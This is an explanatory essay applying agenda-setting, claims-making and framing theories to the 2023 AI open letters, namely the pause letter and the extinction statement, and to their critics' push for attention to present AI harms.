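# How open letters and public statements shape which AI risks get attention

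## What are agenda-setting, claims-making and framing?

An open letter is a public appeal to a government, a company or the world at large that its organisers publish with the names of its supporters. Since 2023, people worried about artificial intelligence (AI), and some of the people who build it, have relied heavily on such letters, along with shorter statements, essays and social media posts. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The DAIR Institute, a research group founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, responded with a statement calling for attention to the harms AI was already causing. Much of the disagreement was about which dangers deserved attention.

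Disputes over which risks deserve attention are much older than AI, and social scientists use three terms to describe them. Agenda-setting is influencing which issues people or institutions focus on, as distinct from what they conclude about them. Claims-making is persuading others that a condition is a problem and that someone must act on it. Framing is selecting some aspects of an issue to suggest a problem, a cause, a judgement and a remedy. A single letter usually involves all three.

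An invented case will help distinguish agenda-setting, claims-making and framing. A man with chest pain asks a chatbot what to do. It tells him he probably has indigestion, so he goes to bed, and he dies in the night. His family posts the conversation online. The death might stay a private tragedy, become a national issue, or lead to a new law, and the facts of the case don't determine which.

### Agenda-setting

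The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw, two journalism professors, tested this during the 1968 US presidential campaign and published the study as *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They randomly selected names from the voter lists of five precincts in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and interviewed 100 people who had not yet definitely decided how to vote, since these seemed the most open to campaign news. Interviewers asked each person to name the two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying.

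Over the same weeks, McCombs and Shaw collected coverage from the nine sources that supplied almost all of the town's political news: four regional newspapers, the *New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the evening broadcasts of NBC and CBS. They sorted the news and the voters' answers into the same categories, and separated major news items, such as a lead story or a television report of 45 seconds or more, from minor ones. Then they compared how much the media and the voters emphasized each main issue. The correlation was 0.967 for major items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match.

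Those numbers are unusually high for social science, partly because of how they were calculated. The tables list just five main issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), and the calculation compares the voters as one block with the media as another. It doesn't show that any particular voter who read more about Vietnam came to care more about it. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged this and asked later researchers to match individuals with the news they actually used. The correlation also varied widely between outlets. For major items, it was 0.96 with the *New York Times* but only 0.30 with *Time*.

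In a second, more informative test in the same study, McCombs and Shaw compared news coverage with the priorities of the 45 respondents who leaned towards a candidate. In 18 of 24 comparisons, these priorities matched the news as a whole better than they matched coverage of the preferred candidate's party. The opposite would be expected if voters noticed only the news about their own side.

None of this shows which way the influence ran. Editors may have led voters, they may have printed what they thought voters already cared about, or both may have been reacting to the same war and the same unrest. McCombs and Shaw conceded that their correlations did not prove agenda-setting but argued that it was still the likeliest explanation. They reasoned that few voters saw national politics except through the media, so voters could hardly have been responding to events independently. Journalists'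 tastes in news also usually differ from their readers', so such a close match was unlikely to come from editors catering to voters. And none of the nine outlets was based in Chapel Hill. These are decent arguments, but the study measured coverage and opinion only once, so it can't show which changed first. Studies that follow both over time provide better evidence. They include the Swedish research that *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites for a continuing effect of traditional news.

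The argument that people depend on the media is weaker for AI than it was for a presidential campaign in 1968. Plenty of people use chatbots themselves, and the dead man's family did not need an editor to publish his conversation. Suppose press coverage of chatbot deaths triples and a poll then finds more people worried about chatbots. The coverage may have caused the worry, or a month of problems with a popular product may have caused both.

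McCombs and Shaw's data on voters measured the public agenda, which is the set of issues the public considers important. The policy agenda is the set of issues that officials are actively working on, and the two can differ. For example, a chatbot death can lead the news for a fortnight while no official drafts anything, and a standards body can spend a year on rules for medical chatbots that few voters have heard of. The public can also consider an issue important without knowing much about it. Cobb and Elder (1971), political scientists who studied how issues reach government, called popular knowledge of political issues "abominable" and noted that people tend to screen out information that conflicts with what they believe.

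The best-known account of how issues reach the policy agenda comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently of one another:

- In the problem stream, statistics, accidents and complaints persuade officials that some condition needs attention.
- In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals and argue over them, often years before any politician wants one.
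- In the politics stream, elections, changes of staff, organised pressure and the national mood alter what governments are willing to do.

A policy window is a short period in which someone can join the three streams. A disaster or a new minister may open one. Kingdon uses the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who wait for such a window with a proposal ready. In the chatbot case, the man's death belongs to the problem stream. If a health department already has a draft rule requiring chatbots to send anyone with chest pain to the emergency services, and a newly elected government wants to look firm with technology companies, the rule may go through in weeks. Without the draft, the window will probably close before anyone has written one. An open letter can add to the sense that there is a problem and to the political pressure, but it is a poor place to work out the details of a regulation.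 On Kingdon's account, a law that follows a famous letter may result more from an existing draft and an election than from the letter.

### Claims-making

Agenda-setting theory starts with conditions that people already treat as issues. In *Constructing Social Problems* (1977), the sociologists Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse asked how a condition becomes an issue. They defined a social problem as the activity of people who complain, make demands and campaign about a condition. Without this activity, there may be suffering but there is no social problem. Miller (2018) recounts in *Reflections on Constructing Social Problems* that they gave petition drives and publicity campaigns as examples, so the theory also covers open letters.

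Spector and Kitsuse wrote of "putative" conditions, meaning roughly "alleged" ones. Schneider (2018), in *Spector and Kitsuse's 'Radical' Theory of Social Problems, Forty Years On*, explains that they set aside whether the conditions existed, without denying that they did, to study a claim's viability, meaning whether people take it up and sustain it. One of their examples was the accusation in the 1970s that Soviet psychiatrists were diagnosing political dissidents as mentally ill. A sociologist could trace how the American Psychiatric Association and related groups handled that charge without ruling on whether it was correct. Critics have charged that analysts who work this way choose which claims to doubt.

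A researcher taking the same approach to the chatbot death would ask who calls it part of a pattern, what evidence they offer, and who repeats the claim, but would not estimate how often chatbots give fatal advice. This works well for explaining why some AI risks get more attention than others, but it doesn't help a government decide which risks are real.

Spector and Kitsuse also outlined the typical stages of a social problem. Claim-makers persuade others that their concern is justified, and then that their proposed response is reasonable. Once institutions have adopted a response, new claim-makers criticize it as inadequate, and some eventually set up rival institutions. Miller objects that later research, even on the early stages, mostly picks campaigns that went on to succeed. Research on open letters risks the same bias, because the letters people remember are the ones that got noticed.

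In *Rhetoric in Claims-Making*, the sociologist Joel Best (1987) used three categories from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin to analyze the claims made in the American campaign about missing children. Grounds are the statements of fact. In that campaign, they included a broad definition of a missing child, horrific examples and large estimates of how many children were missing. Warrants are the reasons why the facts demand action, in this case that children are priceless and blameless. Conclusions are the actions the claim-makers want.

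Grounds often include numbers, which can change as people repeat them. *Making Social Problems*, a university textbook chapter, retells a case that Best made famous. The Children's Defense Fund, an American charity, had stated that the number of American children killed each year by guns had doubled since 1950. A doctoral student rewrote this to say that the number had doubled *every year* since 1950. If one child had been killed in 1950, doubling every year would mean more than 35 trillion deaths in 1995.

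In the chatbot case, the grounds would be the death, an estimate of how many people ask chatbots about symptoms, and probably a catchy name for the problem. A warrant might be that a company offering medical advice owes its users the same care a doctor would. The conclusion might be that medical chatbots should need a licence. Separating these parts shows what opponents disagree about. One critic may doubt the estimate. Another may accept every fact but reject the warrant, holding that an adult who consults a machine does so at their own risk, and better statistics won't settle that disagreement.

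Four groups make many of the claims about AI. AI safety advocates prioritise preventing catastrophic or existential harm from advanced AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI ethics researchers focus mainly on accountability, corporate power and present harms (those AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour abuses and fraud). Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most limits on it. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. They make claims about AI's dangers and are also the subject of other people's claims.

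These labels describe priorities, and people don't always fit just one. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and presented it as a company devoted to safety. Gebru co-led a team on AI ethics at Google before starting DAIR. Institutions also mix the vocabularies. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón et al., 2023), a training workbook from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, defines AI ethics as a field concerned with the social and moral implications of producing and using AI. That definition covers much of what safety advocates do, and the same series includes a volume called *AI Safety in Practice*.

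### Framing

These groups could all make claims about the chatbot death, but their claims would differ. The standard tool for describing the difference is the political communication scholar Robert Entman's concept of framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Frames define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. In Entman's example, the cold war frame in American news, the problem was a civil war abroad, the cause was communist rebels, the judgement was that they were atheistic aggressors, and the remedy was American support for the other side.

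Here is how members of each group might frame the chatbot death. The entries are invented and simplified, and many real people would combine framings from different rows.

| Speaker | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics researcher | A company is supplying unsafe medical advice | It released a product without proper testing, and no one could hold it to account | It put growth ahead of patients | Legal liability and independent audits |
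| AI safety advocate | Developers can't reliably control what their systems do | Training methods that engineers only partly understand | Building stronger systems before fixing this is reckless | Safety tests before release, and limits on more capable models |
| Accelerationist | People still lack good medical advice | The model was too weak, and doctors are scarce | Delay costs lives too | Better models, sooner, with few new rules |
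| Frontier AI company | A known kind of error got past the safeguards | A gap in training and testing | The company acted in good faith and must do better | An updated model and shared industry standards |

The speakers in the table could all be telling the truth, but each leaves things out, and Entman held that omissions may matter as much as inclusions. He pointed to the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when elites argued fiercely over the two remedies offered in the news, which were war now or sanctions now with war probably later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait fell outside the frame, so journalists did not treat it as newsworthy. As a result, it won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it.

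Entman's main example of how strongly frames can affect people was an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked subjects to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, 22 per cent chose it. The two descriptions were logically identical, which is unusual in politics. The rows of the table draw on different facts, so a reader who moves from one to another may be learning something as well as yielding to the wording. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own settled ideas to it.

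There is no sharp line between framing and agenda-setting. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how researchers who first studied the prominence of issues went on to study the prominence of an issue's attributes, which is close to framing. The distinction is still useful for AI because a letter can change whether people see AI as a top issue without changing which danger comes to mind when they think of it, or the reverse.

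### Competition, and keeping issues out

Even a well-framed problem has to compete for limited attention. Hilgartner and Bosk, two sociologists, built their 1988 model of how social problems rise and fall on the premise that public attention is scarce. Problems compete in arenas such as the news media, and each arena has a finite "carrying capacity". McCombs and Shaw mentioned that a newspaper of their day used about 15 per cent of the material available to it. Big Think, an online magazine, lists drama, novelty, the danger of saturation and the rhythm of organisational life among the principles by which arenas select problems in this model. As a result, according to a summary quoted in Hudson's *Celebrity status*, a few problems become celebrities, a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists keep them alive, and the majority stay on the margins.

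That list of principles does not include severity. Climate scientists' warnings about global warming drew little public attention until the heat and drought of the summer of 1988, though the underlying physics had not changed. Similarly, a single death linked to a chatbot, with a readable transcript, may get more attention than a careful estimate of thousands of slightly worse diagnoses. The fiftieth such death will get less coverage than the first, unless someone finds a new angle.

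If space is finite, one group could gain attention at another's expense, which helps to explain why arguments about AI risk get so bitter. But in Hilgartner and Bosk's model, the arenas are linked, so attention in one can feed back through the others and make a problem more prominent. For example, a newspaper series can prompt a parliamentary hearing, which produces more news. A very prominent problem might reduce attention to related problems or increase it.

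In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that a person or group can exercise power by sustaining values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues from coming up in public at all. They thought their colleagues had overlooked this kind of power because they studied only open competition. Robert Dahl, for example, had judged influence in New Haven, Connecticut, by who got proposals through and who blocked them. A citizens' commission there had neither initiated nor vetoed anything against the mayor's wishes, and Dahl took this as a sign that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz found it just as plausible that the commission was so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would oppose.

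Suppose that after the chatbot death a health ministry sets up a working group with the companies, and the group spends a year on warning labels and age limits. Nobody raises legal liability, because the officials expect that the companies would then withdraw their products from the country. A researcher who counted defeated bills or coded headlines would miss this, but could look for abandoned drafts or ask officials what they had decided against proposing. Even that may not be enough, since Bachrach and Baratz thought that dominant groups may not know they are dominant if nobody has ever seriously challenged them.

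## What did the open letters of 2023 claim, and why did people sign them?

### A request for research in 2015

Eight years before its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter that was much easier to sign. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes the potential benefits of AI as huge and asks for research on how to obtain them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January 2015, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Early signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and all three founders of DeepMind. The letter had close to 7,000 signatures when *AI Magazine* reprinted it, and later more than 11,000.

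The signatories called for work that could start at once in fields from economics and law to computer security, and they didn't ask anyone to stop what they were doing. Researchers were mostly asking other researchers and potential funders for more research, which few scientists oppose. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, wanted a text that could unite people who feared superhuman AI with people who thought the press was exaggerating the danger.

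### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's next famous letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), contained a request that would have cost particular companies money. It is dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the companies couldn't arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

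The letter presents the dangers as questions. Should machines be free to fill the media with propaganda and falsehoods? Should they take over every job, "including the fulfilling ones"? Should anyone build nonhuman minds that could one day replace humans? And should humanity "risk loss of control of our civilization"? Propaganda was already a familiar complaint about software in 2023, but nobody had built the machines that the last two questions concern. The first footnote is similarly mixed. It lists *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that far surpass humans, along with a paper on the harms of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The citation evidently didn't satisfy Gebru, whose institute published the counter-statement described earlier.

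The signatories declared that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They also cited OpenAI's own statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signatories replied, "We agree. That point is now."

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published on 31 March, set out the details of the pause. It would cover only the largest training runs, which "a very small pool of actors" could carry out. Other research could continue, and existing products could stay on the market. During the six months, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter's other proposals included new regulators, tracking of large stocks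 of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic material, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

The institute wanted all the labs to pause together because it believed that they would like to pause but feared falling behind rivals, and that a joint commitment would relieve this pressure. Nobody could say exactly what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant for a system that did not exist yet, so the institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure. It also conceded that the policies on its list would take longer than six months.

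Staff at the institute wrote the letter after consulting experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign. On 29 March, when the letter became news, Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May. Aguirre (2024), the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the total was above 30,000 a year after the letter's publication.

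Some of the first signatures were fake. The letter had leaked on social media before the institute was ready to publish it, and people maliciously added names. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop Dangerous AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that the false signatories included Chinese president Xi Jinping, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. Aguirre said in Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake, and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name then appeared again, and the institute stopped displaying new signatures until it had verified them.

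The genuine list was also weak, because it included few people from the companies best placed to pause. A few Google DeepMind researchers signed, but nobody from OpenAI did, and PBS reported that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected the idea of a voluntary pause. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Most signatories were professors, writers and executives of other businesses, who had no giant training runs to pause.

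The six months passed without a pause. In the Future of Life Institute's *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023), Aguirre complained that the companies acknowledged massive risks and the potential need for a pause but would not say when or how they might slow down. Tegmark sounded happier in Albergotti's interview, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (2023), where he said he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He said his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many were anxious but feared being branded "Luddite scaremongers".

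The institute had described its aims somewhat differently in March, when its FAQ called a pause by the competing companies "the central hope". The two accounts are compatible, since people often ask for more than they expect to get. But Tegmark was speaking after the fact, and campaigners have an obvious motive for redefining success once a request has failed. On the anniversary, the Future of Life Institute (2024) again acknowledged that the pause had not happened, while celebrating a year of "progress and momentum".

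### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement, 22 words long, about the risk of extinction from AI. The signatories wanted reducing that risk to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and they gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

The heads of three leading AI companies signed it: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, who had left Google that month to speak more freely about the technology's dangers. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories from the field. Gates also signed. Someone had forged his and Altman's names in March, but this time the organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal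 contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Meta's leaders did not sign, and neither did Musk or Wozniak.

The organisers first showed the statement to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. It then reached the major labs, where some employees added their names. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that it was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the statement's preamble, which similarly explains that people can find it difficult to speak up about the most severe risks. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an online announcement of the release, expressed the hope of moving existential risk from AI further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme.

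Hendrycks and Tegmark were therefore describing the same obstacle. If they were right, embarrassment had kept an issue out of debate without anyone having to defeat it, which resembles the hidden power Bachrach and Baratz wrote about. But this description fits some signatories better than others. Earlier in May, Altman had told a US Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong", and Hawking and Musk had been warning about AI for years.

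The statement contains no argument that AI could cause extinction, so it relies heavily on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war to persuade readers. Governments already accept that both deserve treaties, agencies and budgets. In the press release, Hendrycks said that pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19, and that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

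The word "alongside" puts AI on a list of serious risks without implying that it is as likely as a pandemic or deserves as much money. Someone who thought extinction from AI very improbable could still sign because even a small chance of it deserves some attention from governments. The centre's press release used a stronger headline, which described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose's report used the phrase "on a par with".

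The centre deliberately left out any policy request. Hendrycks told Roose that he hadn't wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would dilute the message. In an email quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say*, he argued that useful discussions of policy could come only after people widely acknowledged the stakes. Some signatories did have proposals. Altman supported government licences for makers of the largest models, and he and two colleagues had suggested an international body like the one that monitors nuclear energy. In Spector and Kitsuse's terms, the centre was trying to establish that the concern was justified before arguing over a response.

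### What the shorter text gained and gave up

Best's categories of facts (grounds), reasons to act (warrants) and demands (conclusions) show how differently the two texts work.

| | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | AI is becoming "human-competitive"; labs are in an "out-of-control race"; nobody can reliably control the results, which may include propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilization | AI carries a risk of extinction; no cause, probability or date |
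| Warrants | Unelected technology executives should not make such decisions; developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable | Extinction belongs with dangers that the world already takes seriously |
| Conclusions | A six-month pause, a government moratorium if companies refuse, audited safety protocols and a list of new policies | Make the risk a global priority; no action, deadline or responsible party |

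The statement's biggest gain was the signatures of the people building the technology. According to *Making Social Problems*, claim-makers usually supply a victim and a villain. In the pause letter, the companies come close to being the villain, racing recklessly and making decisions that belong to everyone. In the statement, all of humanity is the potential victim but there is no villain, so chief executives could sign it without accusing themselves of wrongdoing.

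The statement's brevity also left less to dispute. Hendrycks said that with a longer text "people might object to small details", which is roughly what had happened with Altman and the pause letter. Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that 22 words could hardly contain more technical nuance than the letter Altman had criticized, but they did leave out the call for a pause. Journalists could also print the statement in full, so its supporters didn't have to rely on summaries.

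The drawback of the statement was that signing it committed nobody to anything. There is no agreed test of whether a risk has become "a global priority", whereas anyone could see by September that the pause hadn't happened. Meyer thought this was part of the attraction for people like Altman, because the statement made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. That is a guess about motives, and Altman was publicly asking for regulation at the time. But he could sign the statement without changing anything at OpenAI, which was not true of the pause letter.

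The centre also gave up breadth by leaving out propaganda and unemployment, which the pause letter mentions. Hendrycks raised misinformation and malicious use in the press release, which also calls it "crucial" to address harms that people already feel, but the signatories had signed only the one-sentence statement, and newspapers quoted that. Meyer's main worry was that AI would slowly damage society as social media had, and he noted that the statement "doesn't even go there". Critics of both texts made a broader version of this complaint.

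Finally, the statement gives less reasoning than the pause letter. The letter at least sketches a mechanism, in which companies race to build systems that they don't understand. The statement doesn't explain how AI could kill everyone, and shows only that Hinton, Bengio and several hundred others consider the risk serious. Their opinion is some evidence, since they know the technology well, but readers have to take it on trust.

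### Why people signed the pause letter

The signatures alone don't show why people signed. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, who signed the extinction statement despite the risk of drawing attention away from the climate, told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), which two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote for a course, is a small study of why people signed the pause letter.

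Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories, mostly in late April and early May 2023. Those who had no time for an interview could fill in a form.

Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Several did not like the text. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, explained that nobody agrees with everything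 in such a document, and that he signed because on average it matched his views.

These signatories did agree that AI companies were moving too fast, and they hoped a public letter would influence companies, governments or the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it might give "some cover to companies for being cautious". Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was thinking of governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Others wanted to reach the public. Joe Kwon, a researcher, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposals for regulation, even if the moratorium failed. For these people, the pause was mainly a way to get the issue onto the agenda, much as Tegmark later described it.

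The signatories also had different ideas of the danger. Struckman and Kupiec report that most of the signatories they heard from did not envision the letter's apocalyptic scenario. "Doomsday is not upon us," said Vardi, who was more worried about polarisation, phishing emails and lost jobs. Winfield was angry about how companies treated content moderators in Kenya, a concern usually associated with the letter's critics. Others mentioned people becoming attached to chatbots, cloned voices in fake kidnappings, and the concentration of power in a few firms. But James Koppel, a software specialist, put extinction first, and argued that even a 1 per cent chance of it would be reason enough not to build such systems.

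The study cannot show how common any of these views were. About three-quarters of the people contacted did not contribute, and those who did may have been unusually thoughtful or unusually keen to explain their reservations. They came from the early signatories, many of whom the institute had approached personally, so they may have had little in common with the tens of thousands who signed later. At least one person quoted at length, a retired Microsoft executive, had not signed. Struckman and Kupiec were open about most of this and described their sample as exceptionally small and biased. They were less careful with the total number of signatures, which they put at over 50,000 when the institute's own count was still below 30,000.

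Timing is another problem, because by late April the letter was famous and no company had paused, so people who had hoped for a pause in March had a reason to say they never expected one. The contributors also read and approved what Struckman and Kupiec wrote about them. Still, even an unrepresentative sample can show that some prominent people signed while disagreeing with much of the letter, as Vardi and Baeza-Yates did under their own names. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the 30,000 signatures as votes for a pause, or as a count of people who expected machines to take over.

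The same caution probably applies to the extinction statement, even though a single sentence gives signers less to disagree with. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training software by trial, error and reward), signed both texts. When Struckman interviewed him a month before the statement came out, his worries included propaganda, companies that release products without proper engineering, and systems that pursue the goal they were given instead of the one the person intended.

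## What did critics want on the agenda instead?

### Harms that already exist

The pause letter cites a 2021 paper nicknamed "Stochastic Parrots". On 31 March 2023, four of that paper's authors replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), which named three harms already under way. AI companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data to make products that profit a few firms. Synthetic media was reproducing old forms of oppression and polluting the supply of information. And a handful of people were accumulating power, which deepened inequality.

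Gebru and her co-authors blamed decisions that companies make for profit and wanted regulation to change them. Companies would have to disclose their training data and model designs, make clear when media is synthetic, and answer for what their products produce. The group also wanted other people to have a say, including artists whose work companies had taken and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering chatbots' output.

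Gebru and her three co-authors overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. Its signatories had asked for watermarks on synthetic media, which the four had themselves proposed in 2021. Their complaint was fair on working conditions and data. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, came close to the language of agenda-setting when she told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), that the letter "asserts a set of priorities and a narrative on AI".

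Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Emily Bender gave a longer list of harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. It includes wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They also objected to the evidence companies were contributing to the debate. Microsoft researchers had claimed in a 155-page paper to find "intelligence" in GPT-4, and OpenAI had said its model could solve problems that weren't in its training data. Nobody outside the company could check the second claim, because OpenAI wouldn't describe the data. Hanna and Bender called much of this work "junk science" and urged policymakers to rely on independent scholarship, including social science.

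Both texts object to describing AI as an agent with aims of its own. The pause letter refers to "powerful digital minds". Gebru and colleagues argued that such language makes people imagine a being behind the text, so they trust what it tells them and hold it responsible when things go wrong. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. Saying that the chatbot misdiagnosed the man with chest pain blames the program rather than the company, which his family can sue for selling medical advice it hadn't tested.

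Safety advocates can accept that builders are responsible for their AI systems and still use agent language. A farmer is responsible for a bull that gets out, and calling it a bull doesn't excuse the farmer. The pause letter's signatories also blamed the labs. They wrote about goals and control because they expected systems to act in ways their builders didn't intend, and engineers who refuse to ask what goal a system is pursuing may miss such behavior. Gebru and her co-authors cited only their own earlier paper for the claim that agent language misdirects blame, and experiments are needed to establish whether it does so in practice.

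Hanna and Bender's claim that language models have no ability to reason has held up poorly, because models have since solved problems whose answers were in nobody's training data. But the harms they list don't depend on that claim. Even a very simple program can lead police to arrest the wrong man. Safety advocates rarely deny that these harms exist, but reply that present harms don't show that worse ones aren't coming.

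The objection to agent language has since extended to the name of the field. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that John McCarthy and his colleagues coined it as marketing to tie together the projects in a grant proposal. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that "super intelligence" was a better name. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, responded that such words "misdirect public concern" and derail policy.

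### Criti-hype, and a demand for accountability

In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accused the pause letter of "criti-hype", which is criticism that repeats the seller's claims about how powerful the product is. Their example was the letter's claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", which relied on OpenAI's own paper reporting GPT-4's high marks in exams designed for people. Kapoor and Narayanan thought exam results revealed little about usefulness at work, and that the letter flattered companies by portraying them as makers of "otherworldly tools".

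For each risk in the letter, they then pointed to a related one that was already hurting people. The letter warns of floods of propaganda, but they were more worried about people relying on careless machine-written text. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. In response to the letter's warning about the loss of all jobs, they cited workers who earned less than two dollars an hour filtering toxic material for ChatGPT. They also thought hackers taking over chatbot assistants was a more pressing problem than losing control of civilization. They wanted to address these risks through product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for a search engine and a medical application.

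The concept of criti-hype is a useful warning that claims that began in a company's publicity need outside evidence, even when critics repeat them. But these claims can be true. A doctor who worries about overdoses, for example, may be right to repeat a drug company's claim that its new painkiller is extremely strong. By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were themselves writing that they expected AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly.

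AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation based in Berlin, has made the most systematic case against centring the debate on a future superintelligence. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously, but they make three arguments against focusing solely on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities.

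First, they object to technological determinism. Once people assume that AGI is coming, they ask how to align it with human values and stop asking what kinds of AI they want or who should build it, which leaves citizens very little to decide.

The second argument concerns arithmetic. Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today, often multiply the probability of an outcome by its value. Suppose that a trillion people could live in the future. Then an action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives on average:

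10¹² people × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁶ people

A reform that prevents ten thousand wrongful arrests counts for less than that, although nobody knows whether one in a million is the right number. Loi and colleagues point out that probabilities for coin flips come from counting many flips, while those for AGI are experts' personal judgements about something that has never happened. They also suspect that such calculations favour dangers with short, simple causes. Violations of human rights might erode democracy, which might leave governments unable to cooperate against a later existential threat. They consider that route to collapse about as plausible as a machine with the wrong goals, but it's much harder to put into a formula. They admit that this argument needs empirical research.

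Third, they argue that prioritizing extinction is not politically neutral, though it seems so because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. A method that adds up future lives leaves little room for the view that some rights should never be traded away.

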